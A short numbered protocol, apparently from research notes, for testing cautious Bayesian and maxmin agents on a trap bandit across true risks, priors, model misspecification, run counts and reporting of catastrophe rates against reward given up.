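1. Calculate the break-even risk, then run the agents at several true risks on both sides of it. For the trap bandit, 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 99% would do.
2. Give the Bayesian agents priors on both sides of the break-even point, and test each prior at every true risk. Include a rule between the two extremes, such as an average with a limit on harm.
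3. Run the maxmin agent with the correct set, then with the dangerous model missing, then with a false model added. If the set is an ensemble of trained networks, include cases that all of them get wrong.
4. Use enough runs to see rare disasters. If there are no catastrophes in $n$ independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. This is 1.5% for 200 runs, and it takes 3,000 runs to bring it down to 0.1%.
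5. Report the average and both tails. One tail is the catastrophe rate and the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. The other is the reward that the cautious agent missed in runs where the bold action was safe. Dividing the total reward given up by the number of catastrophes prevented gives a price that the operator can accept or refuse.
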